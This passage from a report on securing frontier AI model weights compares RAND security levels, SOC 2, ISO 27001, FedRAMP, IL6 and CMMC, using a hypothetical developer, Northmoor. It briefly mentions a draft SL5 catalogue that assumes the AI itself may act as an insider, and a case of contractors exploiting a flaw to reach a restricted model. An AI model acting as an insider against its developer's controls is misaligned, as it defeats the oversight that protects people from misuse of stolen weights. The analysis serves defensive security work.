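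Northmoor's promise also covers any one employee of its cloud providers. A technician at Cloud A who can open the servers may not need Northmoor's approval, and Northmoor has no personnel file on them. Northmoor would have to show that Cloud A has equivalent controls, or publicly narrow its promise. If it passed all of these checks, it would have good evidence about one attack vector, but it would still need evidence about the 30 others on RAND's SL3 list.

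### Attackers who use AI

RAND scored what attackers could do in 2024 and warned that some kinds of attack might become much easier. AI has since given attackers new help. In June 2026, the governments of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand jointly warned that AI models capable of serious hacking were months away from wide availability. According to The Cipher Brief's *When Hackers Get AI Co-Pilots*, this puts skills that once needed a trained team within reach of mid-tier criminal groups.

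A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. RAND treats finding a single zero-day and having direct access to many as separate attack vectors. Attackers with large supplies of zero-days are one reason SL4 needs four independent security layers. R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos, a model available only to approved partners, flagged more than 10,000 serious zero-days across about 50 organisations.

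If criminals get similar tools, RAND's rule would move some SL4 measures down to SL3. A developer that met the 2024 benchmark might then no longer stop the attackers that benchmark covers, even though its systems had not changed.

Defenders can use the same tools. R&D World notes that Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in a single version of Firefox with Mythos's help. Outside experts cited by The Cipher Brief also doubted that the threat was wholly new. The governments mainly repeated familiar advice to install fixes faster and control who has access. That advice is sensible, but following it doesn't make an old assessment valid again. Nevo expects attackers to adopt new tools faster than defenders, who often need evaluations and approvals first.

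SL3 is defined by the attackers it covers, so the definition still works when the list of measures goes out of date. A developer claiming SL3 should therefore state which year's list it met and when the threat estimates were last reviewed. RAND's 2026 list is a better basis than the 2024 benchmark, but it will also go out of date.

### Meeting most of the list

Suppose Northmoor has implemented 250 of the 262 controls. It could advertise "95% compliance with SL3", but the missing 12 might all concern the rented servers, and the other 250 wouldn't make up for them.

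The percentage also depends on how the controls are divided. GitLab (2026), a software company that wrote its own control framework, found that NIST's single control for managing accounts covers at least six activities that auditors test separately. One entry in a RAND table likewise covers both encrypting the weights and restricting access to authorised staff. A developer that did only one of these could score zero, a half or one on that entry.

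An assessor could refuse to award the level unless every control is in place. That rule is clear, but it would penalise a developer that had replaced one measure with a better one, which RAND explicitly allows. Reporting by attack vector would be more informative, showing which of the 31 the developer defends against fully, partly or not at all. A customer would learn more from a finding that Northmoor meets SL3 except against bribed cloud staff than from a score of 95%.

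Developers may have some measures from a higher level before they finish a lower one, so expensive SL4 hardware doesn't show that a developer has reached SL3. In a May talk, *Security*, Thiergart (2025) guessed that most frontier developers were just finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, while a few might be doing "some SL4". Thiergart stressed that this was a personal estimate. Starting early can make sense, since RAND advises developers in a hurry to begin work on slow measures while they finish the easier ones.

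### Whether anyone can reach SL5

Some experts RAND consulted in 2024 thought that no defence would do much against the most capable states. Nevo is more hopeful, but wrote that no existing facility or security plan would allow full use of frontier AI while defending it against such attackers. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help, and whether anyone can adequately secure long-distance links between sites.

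RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) offers the strongest reply, arguing that developers can already build SL5 facilities with proven technologies. The facilities would run trained models but not train new ones. They would divide the system into strictly separated parts, use links that carry data in only one direction, and rely on mathematical proofs that critical components behave as designed. Operators would have to accept limited connections, fixed software and restricted physical access. RAND recommends such sites for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

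This is compatible with Nevo's doubt, because a sealed site that runs fixed software doesn't make full use of frontier AI. Such a site also does little for the case that most concerns Thiergart and colleagues, a developer whose models carry out its research, because that developer needs to train new models and change its code all the time. A developer that claimed SL5 for its entire research operation would be claiming to have solved problems that the Task Force still lists as open. A claim of SL5 for one sealed site is more believable, but RAND is still calling for detailed design and prototypes. Until a very capable team has attacked a working site, an assessor can confirm that the site follows the design but has little direct evidence that it would stop an OC5 operation.

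## What SOC 2 and ISO 27001 certificates show

Customers who ask a frontier AI developer for proof of its security usually receive commercial certificates. The two best known are SOC 2, which American accountants designed, and ISO 27001, an international standard. Both are older than today's frontier models, and all sorts of companies use them, so readers have to work out how much of a certificate applies to model weights.

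### How a company gets a SOC 2 report

The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) sets the rules for SOC 2. A company hires an accounting firm to examine one of its systems. The result is an examination report from a licensed accountant, as arc42's *SOC 2* points out, though companies often call it a certificate.

The company first chooses what the auditor will examine. AICPA's *2017 Trust Services Criteria for Security, Availability, Processing Integrity, Confidentiality, and Privacy* (2023) has criteria for the five categories in its title, which an auditor can apply to a whole company or to one division. Every SOC 2 report covers security, and the company decides whether to add the others. The criteria are general. For example, they require a company to restrict access to protected information but let it decide how. Each criterion has "points of focus" that suggest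 what to consider. According to EY's *AICPA revises guidance on applying its Trust Services Criteria* (2022), these now encourage companies to consider every type of access, including the service accounts that programs use to log in to other programs. This is useful for weights because the software that runs a model has to read them.

The company's management then writes a description of the system and its boundaries. Plante Moran's *AICPA releases new guidelines for SOC 2 reports* (2019) explains that this description must meet nine criteria. Two require management to disclose its main commitments to customers and any relevant system incidents. Management also signs a statement that the description is fair and the controls are suitable.

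Next, the auditor tests the controls. In a Type I examination, the auditor judges their design as of a single date. In a Type II examination, the auditor also judges how effectively they operated over a period, often six or twelve months. For controls that people carry out many times a year, such as approving access, the auditor usually examines a sample of the instances.

The report has three main parts, according to the Journal of Accountancy: the description, management's statement and the auditor's opinion. A Type II report also lists each test and its result. The opinion gives "reasonable assurance", the accountants' term for high but not absolute confidence. An auditor who finds a few failures lists them as exceptions and may still give a favourable opinion, so a customer should read the test results too.

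### How a company gets an ISO 27001 certificate

ISO 27001 is a standard for information security management systems, the policies, roles and routines that companies use to find and reduce their security risks. The company decides which parts of its business the system covers, assesses the risks there, and chooses controls. It then writes a *statement of applicability*, recording which of the standard's 93 reference controls it uses and why it has left out the rest.

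For ISO 27001, a private certification body audits the company in two stages, first checking its documents and then checking whether staff follow them. The certificate lasts three years, and the auditors return each year for a smaller surveillance audit, as Salesforce's *ISO/IEC 27001:2022 Certificate* (2026) describes. The certificate is short and usually public. It gives the scope and the version of the statement of applicability, but does not list tests or failures.

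Some AI developers also have certificates for ISO 42001, a 2023 standard for managing AI. According to CEPA, a think tank, it requires companies to assign responsibility, assess risks, document decisions, monitor performance and respond to problems. Unlike ISO 27001, it has an auditor look at how the company handles risks from the AI itself, such as biased or harmful outputs. It adds little about protection against theft, because a developer could manage those risks carefully and still leave a copy of its weights badly guarded. Some certificates are also older than the standard for the bodies that issue them. Anthropic (2025) announced its certificate in January 2025, and that standard came out later that year.

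### What the developers' certificates cover

OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026) lists eight products for organisations, six of which are in scope for both SOC 2 Type II and ISO 27001. According to the company's *Trust Portal*, the latest SOC 2 report covers July 2025 to June 2026 and includes every category except processing integrity. *Security & privacy*, also from OpenAI, gives ISO 42001 a wider scope that includes consumer products and models. The company also lists FedRAMP, a US government accreditation, for two separate products.

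Anthropic lists its certificates on a help page about its commercial products. Microsoft's ISO 27001 certificate, the *Certificate of Registration* (2024) from its auditor, Schellman, is much more detailed. It runs to 21 pages and names individual services and sites. It expired in June 2026. Enterprise AI World's *Microsoft’s Azure AI Foundry Models and Security Copilot Achieve ISO/IEC 42001 Certification* reports the scope of Microsoft's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate.

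| Developer | Certificate or report | Publicly stated scope |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | SOC 2 Type II; ISO 27001 | The API (the service through which other companies' software uses the models), Codex, and versions of ChatGPT for organisations |
| OpenAI | ISO 42001 | Consumer and business AI products and models |
| Anthropic | SOC 2 Types I and II; ISO 27001; ISO 42001 | Commercial products, such as Claude for Work and the API |
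| Microsoft | ISO 27001 (to June 2026) | Azure, Dynamics 365 and other online services, with their development, operations and infrastructure |
| Microsoft | ISO 42001 | Azure AI Foundry Models and Security Copilot |

OpenAI's and Anthropic's public scope statements don't name a research cluster or a store of weights, but some copies of the weights are probably in scope. Carahsoft's *TX-RAMP Level 2 Certification* (2026), a reseller's document, states that all processing for Anthropic's API happens in a production environment assessed under SOC 2 Type II, and the servers there must hold the weights to answer requests. Training snapshots and the versions without guardrails that researchers use may not be in scope. Microsoft comes closest to naming training infrastructure, because its certificate lists Azure Machine Learning and Azure Singularity. Microsoft engineers described Singularity in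 2022 as a system for scheduling AI training and other AI work across the company's data centres.

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face shows how much a certificate can leave out. OpenAI's SOC 2 report covers a list of products, but the models that escaped were being tested internally. The period it covers also ended the month before OpenAI disclosed the attack. A customer could have read the whole report without learning anything about the test environment.

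A company can choose to include research in the scope. Schellman's certificate for OneTrust, a privacy-software company, lists research and development among the departments covered. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) tells auditors to obtain a developer's existing SOC 2 and ISO reports and confirm that they cover training environments. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) go further and argue that audits of frontier developers should examine the whole organisation, including models it uses only internally.

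The full SOC 2 report might answer many of these questions, but the public can't read it. OpenAI shows its report to authenticated users of its portal, and Anthropic requires customers to request a copy. Some companies publish a shorter version called SOC 3, which leaves out the detailed tests. Public registries can also omit important details. The Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) confirms that Anthropic has an ISO 42001 certificate but doesn't state the certificate's scope.

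Cloud hosting leaves another gap in what a report covers. Suppose Northmoor gets a SOC 2 report on the service it runs at Cloud A. The auditor will often leave out Cloud A's own controls, such as the locks on the server rooms, and list them as controls Northmoor relies on. A customer then also needs Cloud A's report, and has to check that the two reports cover the same sites and months. Neither report would cover the 60 servers at Cloud B or Northmoor's own training cluster.

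### No named attacker

RAND defines its security levels by the attackers they should stop, but the SOC 2 criteria and ISO 27001 don't specify an attacker. A SOC 2 auditor assesses whether the controls give reasonable assurance that the company met its own commitments. Under ISO 27001, the company assesses its own risks and decides which to accept. It may well consider foreign intelligence agencies, but it could decide that stopping them would cost too much and still get the certificate, if it followed the standard in reaching that decision.

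A developer that can stop only amateurs could have the same certificates as one that can stop crime syndicates. Nobody can tell from a certificate alone whether a developer has reached SL2 or SL3 without examining the controls behind it, so Northmoor can't cite its SOC 2 report as proof that it has reached SL3. This limitation is reasonable for a standard that has to suit both a small payroll firm and a large cloud provider.

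### What a clean sample can hide

Suppose the auditor picks 25 of Northmoor's access approvals at random and finds that staff handled all of them correctly. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)²⁵, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 11%. At 95% confidence, the true failure rate could therefore be as high as about 11%.

A larger sample narrows the range, but slowly. With 60 correct results the limit is about 5%, and the auditor would need about 300 to bring it down to 1%. (A quick approximation for a clean sample of *n* is 3/*n*.)

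If an auditor checks 25 of the 1,200 copies that Northmoor's staff made in 2026 and finds an approval for each, up to about 130 of the 1,200 could still lack one. To be 95% sure that every copy had an approval, the auditor would have to check 1,140 of them.

Many businesses can tolerate a control that fails a few per cent of the time. If a payroll firm pays one invoice without the right signature, it can usually get the money back. Northmoor can't undo the theft of its model weights, and a control that works 99% of the time might still fail when someone tries to steal them.

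The calculation is also valid only if the list the auditor samples from is complete. An engineer who copied the weights without asking anyone won't appear on a list of approvals. The Cloud Security Alliance guidelines address a similar problem with model inventories by telling auditors to compare the inventory with training logs and deployment systems before sampling.

Auditors can test some controls without a large sample. If software refuses every copy request that lacks two approvals, the auditor can inspect the rule once, try to bypass it, and check whether anyone changed it during the year. That is better evidence than 60 correctly signed forms, provided every copy has to go through the software.

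### A stolen key at a certified company

In May and June 2023, hackers linked to China broke into the Microsoft cloud email of 22 organisations and read some of the US commerce secretary's messages. They had obtained a Microsoft signing key, which let them forge the digital passes that Microsoft's servers accept as proof that someone has logged in. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel, investigated and concluded in 2024 that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion. Microsoft had created the key in 2016, and in 2021 it stopped replacing such keys by hand after the process caused an outage. The US State Department noticed the intrusion before Microsoft did, and Microsoft never established how the hackers got the key.

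Schellman gives November 2011 as the original registration date of Microsoft's ISO 27001 certificate. The version Schellman issued in 2024, about a year after the attack, covers Microsoft Accounts, the consumer login service to which the key belonged.

The theft resembles a theft of weights in some important ways. The hackers needed only one small file, copying it left the original in place, and the owner didn't notice. The theft doesn't show that Schellman did its job badly, because an auditor can conclude that a company has a sensible process for managing keys without finding the one old key that the process missed. According to the certificate, ISO 27001 audits are "not designed to detect or prevent criminal activity" and do not guarantee that a company is safe from breaches.

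One breach at a certified company also can't show whether certification reduces risk. Most large technology companies have these certificates, so most of those that are breached will have them too. Measuring the effect would require comparing certified companies with similar uncertified ones, and there are too few frontier developers of either kind for this to work.

### Why certificates are still worth having

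Many thieves get in through ordinary mistakes, such as an account that stays active after its owner has left the company. SOC 2 and ISO 27001 auditors look for these mistakes. If a developer couldn't pass either audit, outsiders would have good reason to doubt that it could stop a criminal gang, let alone a state. Outsiders therefore learn more in this respect when a developer lacks the certificates than when it has them.

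A Type II report also provides evidence that a single visit can't, because faking consistent records over a long period is harder than tidying up for an inspection. OpenAI's two most recent reports cover January to June 2025 and July 2025 to June 2026, so an auditor has examined 18 months of operation without a gap.

An accountant who signs a careless SOC 2 opinion risks a lawsuit and the loss of a licence, unlike the developer's own security team. But the developer pays the accountant, and the accountant owes duties mainly to the developer and the report's intended readers. A member of the public who relied on a badge on a website would therefore probably have no claim. Schellman goes further and provides its certificate for Microsoft "AS IS" and without warranties.

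Certificates can also go out of date quickly. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion about an AI developer may become misleading within days or weeks, and propose that audit findings lapse when their main assumptions no longer hold. Northmoor could move its weights to a new data centre the day after its SOC 2 period ends, and customers might not see an audit of that site for a year.

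Northmoor could make its SOC 2 report more useful by putting the training cluster and the backup inside the system boundary and including its promise about weights among its commitments to customers. The auditor would then have to test the controls that support that promise and list any exceptions. Northmoor would still need someone with experience of real attacks to judge whether those controls would stop a crime syndicate, because an accountant can confirm that two people approved each sampled copy of the weights without knowing how a gang would get around that approval.

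## What government accreditation adds

A company that wants a SOC 2 report or an ISO 27001 certificate largely chooses its own controls. The US government leaves its suppliers less choice. It publishes a catalogue of controls, specifies which ones a system needs, and gives assessors a procedure for testing each one. Several AI services have been through this process, but that doesn't necessarily mean anyone has checked how their developers protect the weights.

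### One control from catalogue to test

NIST's catalogue, SP 800-53, gives each control a code made from its family and a number. AC-3, in the access control family, requires a system to enforce its owner's rules about who may do what. Many controls have optional enhancements. One, AC-3(2), is dual authorisation, the two-person rule that Northmoor relies on when staff copy its weights. NIST leaves a blank for the actions that need two people, and suggests rotating the approvers to make collusion harder. Rotation would help Northmoor too, because a bribed employee could no longer count on a careless manager being the one to approve the copy.

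The catalogue contains about a thousand controls and enhancements, far more than most systems need. A *baseline* is a ready-made selection from it. NIST publishes three security baselines, for systems where a breach would do limited, serious or severe harm. An *overlay* adapts a baseline to a particular kind of system by adding controls, removing them or filling in blanks. All three baselines include AC-3 but leave out AC-3(2), so a developer could meet NIST's High baseline in full and still let one engineer copy the weights without a second person's approval. The SL5 Task Force's overlay closes this gap by adding AC-3(2) and applying it to the weights.

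NIST's manual for assessors, SP 800-53A, breaks each control into points to check. For AC-3(2), the assessor has to find out whether the organisation has listed the actions that need two people, and whether the system enforces the rule for all of them. There are three methods:

- **Examine:** read Northmoor's list and the system's settings. The list might cover copying the weights but forget restoring them from a backup.
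- **Interview:** ask administrators what they do when the second approver is asleep.
- **Test:** try to make a copy with only one approval.

The manual also distinguishes basic, focused and comprehensive assessments. Two assessors could both report that Northmoor satisfies AC-3(2), even if one only skimmed the policy and the other tried every way to get a copy of the weights, so anyone relying on the result should ask which kind of assessment was done.

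### How a cloud service gets approved

The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) checks cloud services for US government agencies. In its older process, Rev5, the provider first works out the *impact level*, which is Low, Moderate or High depending on how much harm would follow if someone exposed, altered or blocked access to the government's data. The High baseline has 410 controls and enhancements. The provider defines the system boundary and writes a security plan explaining how it meets each control, and an accredited third-party assessor tests the controls. An agency official then decides whether to accept the remaining risk and authorise the service. After authorisation, the provider scans for known flaws every month and an assessor returns every year.

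The provider usually hires the assessor, as with SOC 2, but it has much less say over what the assessor tests. The agency also has its own security staff and can withdraw its authorisation. Other agencies can reuse the evidence, though each still makes its own decision. FedRAMP's *What's Changing in 2026* says that far too many people took one authorisation to mean that the whole government had accepted the risk.

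FedRAMP sets a system's impact level by how valuable the government's data is. Like SOC 2, it doesn't grade the system by the attackers it would stop. If agencies use a model only for routine correspondence, its service may need only the Low or Moderate controls, even if a thief could use the model to build weapons.

FedRAMP is replacing Rev5 with a faster process called 20x. It opened 20x to all providers in the summer of 2026, as FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026) describes, and will stop taking new Rev5 applications in June 2027. Under 20x, providers supply measurements called Key Security Indicators instead of long written plans, and these are checked automatically where possible. Four classes replace the impact levels. Class A is a new entry level, and classes B, C and D roughly match Low, Moderate and High. FedRAMP now calls its approval a "certification", to distinguish it from an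 agency's authorisation. According to a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026), providers must report every quarter and disclose some security incidents within as little as 15 minutes.

Automatic checks could produce better evidence about weights than paperwork does. If software tests every day whether each server refuses to copy the weights when only one person has approved, the assessor no longer has to infer a year's behaviour from 25 forms. But FedRAMP has also deleted most of the values it had set for the blanks in NIST's controls, and providers now choose their own. It has replaced plans for fixing weaknesses with a list of weaknesses the provider accepts, because providers mostly used the plans to put off repairs. The list is more candid, but after these changes two services in the same class may differ more than before.

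By early November 2026, the AI search company Perplexity had the only full Class C certification under the new rules. MeriTalk's *Perplexity Earns First Full FedRAMP 20x Class C Certification* reports that 26 companies, including Perplexity, had received limited certifications during the pilot, and that the final rules for Classes B and C require more assurance than the pilot did. No company yet had a 20x certification in Class D, the equivalent of High.

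### Who holds the approvals

OpenAI holds an approval of its own. In April 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that ChatGPT Enterprise and its API had reached the Moderate level, and FedScoop's *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification* lists ChatGPT among the pilot certifications in Class C. Anthropic has mostly reached the government through other companies' clouds. Amazon obtained the approvals that let agencies use Claude and Meta's Llama on its servers, as FedScoop reported. Anthropic's *Claude for government* describes a separate product that runs inside a boundary belonging to Palantir, a data-analysis company. These are some of the main approvals:

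| Service | Approval | Whose cloud or boundary |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Enterprise and API for FedRAMP | FedRAMP Class C (20x pilot) | OpenAI |
| Perplexity Enterprise and API Platform | FedRAMP Class C (full 20x) | Perplexity |
| Gemini for Government | FedRAMP Class B (20x pilot) | Google |
| Claude in Amazon Bedrock | FedRAMP High; Defense Department levels up to 5, and 6 in a separate region | Amazon |
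| Claude on Vertex AI | FedRAMP High; Defense Department level 2 (announced in April 2025), but not level 5 | Google |
| Claude for Government | FedRAMP High | Palantir |

Amazon's approval is evidence about Amazon's servers and staff. The assessor had no particular reason to visit Anthropic's offices or find out which Anthropic researchers can copy Claude's weights. Anthropic has started on a FedRAMP 20x certification for some of its products, but its ordinary business product, Claude Enterprise, has no FedRAMP approval. Anthropic says an outside assessor has confirmed that Claude Enterprise meets a NIST standard for sensitive government information. Customers have to sign a confidentiality agreement to read the assessor's letter.

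### Why training clusters may be outside the boundary

FedRAMP exists to protect the government's data, so its assessments cover the machines that handle that data or could affect its security. They cover a server that answers an agency's questions, including the weights in its memory, but can easily leave out a researcher's copy of the same weights, which handles no government data. OpenAI, for example, serves agencies from a FedRAMP environment, with versions of its products that have fewer features than the commercial ones. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a RAND study (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), notes that developers can reach agencies through approved clouds without applying the full set of controls to their own development environments.

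An agency could argue that the training cluster belongs inside the boundary, because someone who tampered with the model there could corrupt the answers the agency receives. This argument is good for sabotage but weak for theft, because a thief who copies the weights from the cluster doesn't touch the government's data or change the model's answers.

Suppose Northmoor rents another 20 servers in a government region of Cloud B, approved at FedRAMP High. All 280 of its rented servers now hold the same weights, but only 7% of them are in the approved region. The backup and Northmoor's own cluster are also outside it. A thief will presumably avoid the best-guarded servers. The approval is good evidence about the security of those 20 servers, but little evidence that Northmoor is keeping its promise to protect every copy. Northmoor could make the approval more useful by applying the same controls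 everywhere else it stores the weights and paying the same assessor to test them, although FedRAMP doesn't require this.

### Impact Level 6 as a starting point

The Defense Department sets its own impact levels for cloud services. Levels 4 and 5 cover sensitive but unclassified information, and Level 6 (IL6) covers information classified as Secret. The *SL5 Control Catalog*, an unfinished online draft, describes IL6 as four layers of requirements: FedRAMP High, the government's rules for national security systems, an overlay for classified information, and the department's own additions. Where two layers conflict, the later one prevails.

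The draft uses IL6 as its starting point for SL5. This makes sense because IL6 covers Secret information, an obvious target for the foreign intelligence services that SL4 and SL5 are meant to stop. The draft doesn't treat IL6 as sufficient, so it selects different controls, adds new ones, and offers further sets for developers who want to make stronger assumptions, such as that the AI may act as an insider or that the data centre's builder can't be trusted.

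IL6 is also a standard for cloud services, which differ from a frontier developer's research cluster, where many people change the code every day. Anthropic says Claude is available at IL6 in Amazon's Secret region, but the IL6 controls don't protect the copies of Claude that answer the public's requests on commercial servers. To rely on IL6 to protect its weights, Northmoor would have to keep every copy in an IL6 environment, including the ones its researchers use, and many of those researchers would presumably need security clearances.

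### NIST's unfinished overlays for AI

A government overlay for AI developers could add AC-3(2) and specify that it applies to model weights. NIST proposed such an overlay in August 2025, as part of a project to adapt SP 800-53 to AI. It renamed the project in October 2026 because an executive order had told agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* lists five planned overlays, four for organisations that use or adapt AI and one for developers.

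So far NIST has posted a concept paper and, in January 2026, an annotated outline of the overlay for predictive AI (systems that make forecasts or sort things into categories). It has not posted a draft of the overlay for developers. An assessor who wants controls written for model weights can use RAND's 262 controls for SL3 or the Task Force's overlay for SL5, but neither is a government standard.

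### What defence contractors show about self-assessment

Most of what outsiders know about weight security comes from developers' own statements. The Defense Department relied on its contractors in a similar way. From the end of 2017, companies that handled its sensitive unclassified information had to meet 110 NIST requirements, but they generally assessed their own compliance. In 2019 the department's inspector general reported that contractors were not consistently meeting the requirements. The department then created the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), under which outside assessors would check many of the companies.

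Some self-reported scores have turned out to be badly wrong. The contractor MORSECORP gave itself 104 on a scale that runs from −203 to 110, but a consultant it had hired later put the score at −142. The company settled with the Justice Department for $4.6 million in 2025. In November 2026, two related contractors, ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace, settled for $13 million. Legal 500's *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors* (2026) says the government accused them of submitting inaccurate assessments and of lacking a proper security plan for much of 2018 to 2024.

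These cases show that a company can report a high score for years without meeting the requirements. They don't show how common this is, because prosecutors pursue the companies they have reason to suspect. A self-assessment can also have legal force. The ILC companies had to pay even though the government didn't allege a specific breach. A developer that could face a similar penalty has more reason to check its claims before publishing them, but it would face the penalty only if someone discovered that a claim was false.

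The department planned to introduce CMMC in four phases. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Recapping CMMC Level 2 Considerations for Government Contractors* (2025), self-assessments would begin in November 2025, certification by outside assessors in the second year, and Level 3, the highest level, in the third. On 13 July 2026, four months before the second phase, the department suspended it. In its announcement, *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026), the Department of War blamed costs that were driving innovative companies out of defence work. MeriTalk's *DOD CMMC Task Force Seeks Industry Input on Cybersecurity Reforms* quotes the department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, as also citing "severe shortages in third-party assessment capacity".

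CMMC was still paused in mid-November. Contractors at Level 2 assess themselves every three years and confirm each year that they still comply, and the government inspects some of them. National Law Review's *Department of Defense Suspends CMMC Phase II Implementation and Seeks Industry Input* explains that officials are currently barred from requiring outside certification at Level 2 or government assessment at Level 3. So for now, even defence contractors don't need an assessment for the Level 3 measures that RAND included in its SL3 benchmark.

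The reasons for the pause don't suggest that self-assessment works. SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026) reports that more than half of the contractors and others who responded to the department's consultation supported the pause, and that the complaints centred on the burden on smaller businesses. MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking* reports that the head of a five-person company told a congressional hearing he had been quoted just under $200,000 to prepare for an assessment, pay the assessor and fix any problems. That could ruin a tiny firm but is trivial for a company that spends tens of millions of dollars training one model. Only a handful of frontier developers would need assessing, compared with thousands of defence contractors, though assessors who understand large AI clusters may also be scarce.

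Even a fully working CMMC wouldn't normally cover frontier weights that a developer trains for its own business. CMMC protects information that the government creates or possesses, or that a company handles on the government's behalf.

### An authorisation for the developer itself

Mitch and colleagues propose bringing the developer's own systems inside the boundary. Under their hypothetical scheme, SecureAI, federal agencies could buy only AI from authorised developers. A new branch of FedRAMP would set requirements for developers, drawing on NIST's AI standards once they exist and on RAND's security levels until then. A developer would submit a security plan and hire an accredited assessor with expertise in AI security. The authorisation would last for a fixed time, perhaps two years, and a major change to the model would trigger a new assessment. FedRAMP could suspend or revoke the authorisation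 if the developer failed to fix a serious problem.

Mitch and colleagues rate SecureAI medium on the security it achieves, on how likely developers are to comply, and on how well it limits the burden on industry. They rate a compulsory regime, enforced by a regulator, high on the first two and low on the third. These ratings are the researchers' judgements, based on interviews and seven existing regimes in fields such as nuclear power and health care.

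SecureAI gets only a medium rating for security because it is optional. A developer that finds the requirements too expensive can give up its federal customers, so the government can't set rules that cost much more to follow than those customers are worth. But the government could introduce SecureAI through its existing purchasing rules, without a new law from Congress.

The scheme also inherits a weakness from FedRAMP, because it sets the required security mainly by the sensitivity of the government's data. A developer whose model analyses Top Secret intelligence would need the equivalent of SL5. If agencies used the same model only for personnel records, the developer would need something between SL1 and SL3, although a stolen copy would be just as dangerous. The compulsory regime instead sets its tiers by the computing power used to train the model, which is a crude measure of danger but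 doesn't change with the customer.

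## Checking who can reach the weights

Northmoor says 40 of its 900 employees can access its model weights. The number probably comes from a list of people with permission to open the stored file. But there are other ways to get a copy, so the assessor has to find everyone who could use one of them.

### Kinds of access

The most obvious kind of access is permission to read the file that stores the weights. Any person or program with that permission can copy them.

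Other people can run code on a machine that has already loaded the weights. An engineer who can change the software on a server that answers requests may be able to get the weights from the server's memory without permission to open the weights file.

Administrators control the machine and can often give themselves any permission on it or back up its disks. Technicians, guards and cleaners may have physical access, and what they could take depends largely on what the developer has encrypted. Finally, some people can grant access to others. The manager of the login system, for example, might have no access to the weights but be able to approve their own account.

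Someone can use a model without being able to reach its weights. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that in April 2026, an outside tip led Anthropic to discover that a few contractors at data-labelling companies had exploited a flaw to get an API key. For about two weeks, the key let them send requests to Claude Mythos Preview, which they weren't supposed to use, but nobody took any weights.

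Suppose Northmoor and its two cloud providers tell the assessor how many people have each kind of access. The assessor counts each person once, in the first row that applies.

| Kind of access | Who has it | People |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the file | Staff on Northmoor's access list | 40 |
| Running code where the weights are in memory | Engineers who can release software to the servers | 85 |
| Administering the machines | Administrators at Northmoor and both cloud providers | 75 |
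| Physical access | Technicians, guards and cleaners at every site | 140 |
| Granting access | Staff who run the login and permission systems | 10 |

The total is 350 people, so Northmoor's list of 40 includes only about one in nine. Most of the other 310 probably couldn't steal the weights, because encryption, a locked cage or a watchful colleague would stop them. But an assessor who has only the list wouldn't know to check those controls.

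### The access review

The assessor first finds the copies of the weights, because nobody can say who can reach a copy that isn't in the inventory. Northmoor's inventory is a starting point, and other records can show what it leaves out. Any server that answered a request must have held the weights at the time, so the request logs provide a separate list of machines. Training records show which snapshots the cluster saved. Storage bills can also point to missing copies. If the inventory shows one terabyte of storage at Cloud B but Cloud B charges for four, the other three need an explanation.

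For each copy, the assessor then lists the people and software accounts that can reach it. The list should come from the permission system, because managers may not know everyone who has access. For example, Northmoor might give its release team's group access to a folder that holds a copy of the weights. If that group includes the group of on-call engineers, which includes six contractors, then the contractors can reach the weights even though no one decided to give them access.

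Software accounts need the same checks. The program that installs a new model on 260 servers has to read the weights, and anyone who can log in as that program or change its code can reach them too. The assessor should therefore ask the developer to name the owner of each software account and list the people who control it.

The next step is to compare permissions with logs. Suppose only 12 of the 40 people on Northmoor's list opened the file in the past six months. The other 28 may not need permission, and removing it would give a thief fewer accounts to steal. An account that read the weights but isn't on the list is a more serious problem, because it shows that the list is incomplete and may have other gaps. The safeguards Anthropic planned in October 2024 included tools that would let researchers work without direct access to the weights, which would shorten such a list.

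The assessor can easily check people who have left the company by comparing their leaving dates, which the personnel department supplies, with the dates when Northmoor closed their accounts. An average can hide a long delay. If Northmoor closed 29 accounts on the day their owners left and one 45 days later, the average delay is a day and a half, but one former employee had access for more than six weeks. The assessor also looks for people who changed jobs within the company and kept their old permissions, and for digital keys that still work after the person who created them has left. Cloud A has to supply the leaving dates for its own technicians, because Northmoor's personnel department won't have them.

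Emergency accounts are harder to judge because they are meant to bypass the normal rules, so that someone can, for example, repair the approval system when it breaks. The assessor should find out who holds these accounts, whether using one sets off an alarm that its holder can't silence, and whether someone else reviews every use. The uses should also match the outages. If staff used an emergency account 14 times in a year with only three outages, they may have been using it to avoid asking for approval.

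### Whether the second person checks anything

Two-person approval is meant to stop a dishonest employee, or a thief with one stolen password, from getting the weights single-handedly. Anthropic recommended it to AI developers in *Frontier Model Security* (July 2023), saying that large technology companies already worked this way and that even new AI companies could do so too.

By May 2025, Anthropic had implemented its planned version of the rule for its own weights, using software that enforces each step and ends each permission automatically. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic added that people with powerful cloud accounts have to log in again every hour. Its sensitive systems also reject commands from outside approved networks, even if the sender has a valid login.

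These are sensible controls, but outsiders can't tell how many exceptions they have. In 2025, Anthropic listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" as continuing work, so some existed then. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the company's second such report, notes that Anthropic named ten controls on its weights and redacted caveats about six of them, without showing which. Two-person approval could be one of the six. An assessor needs the full list of exceptions, and could say publicly whether any of them lets someone copy the weights alone.

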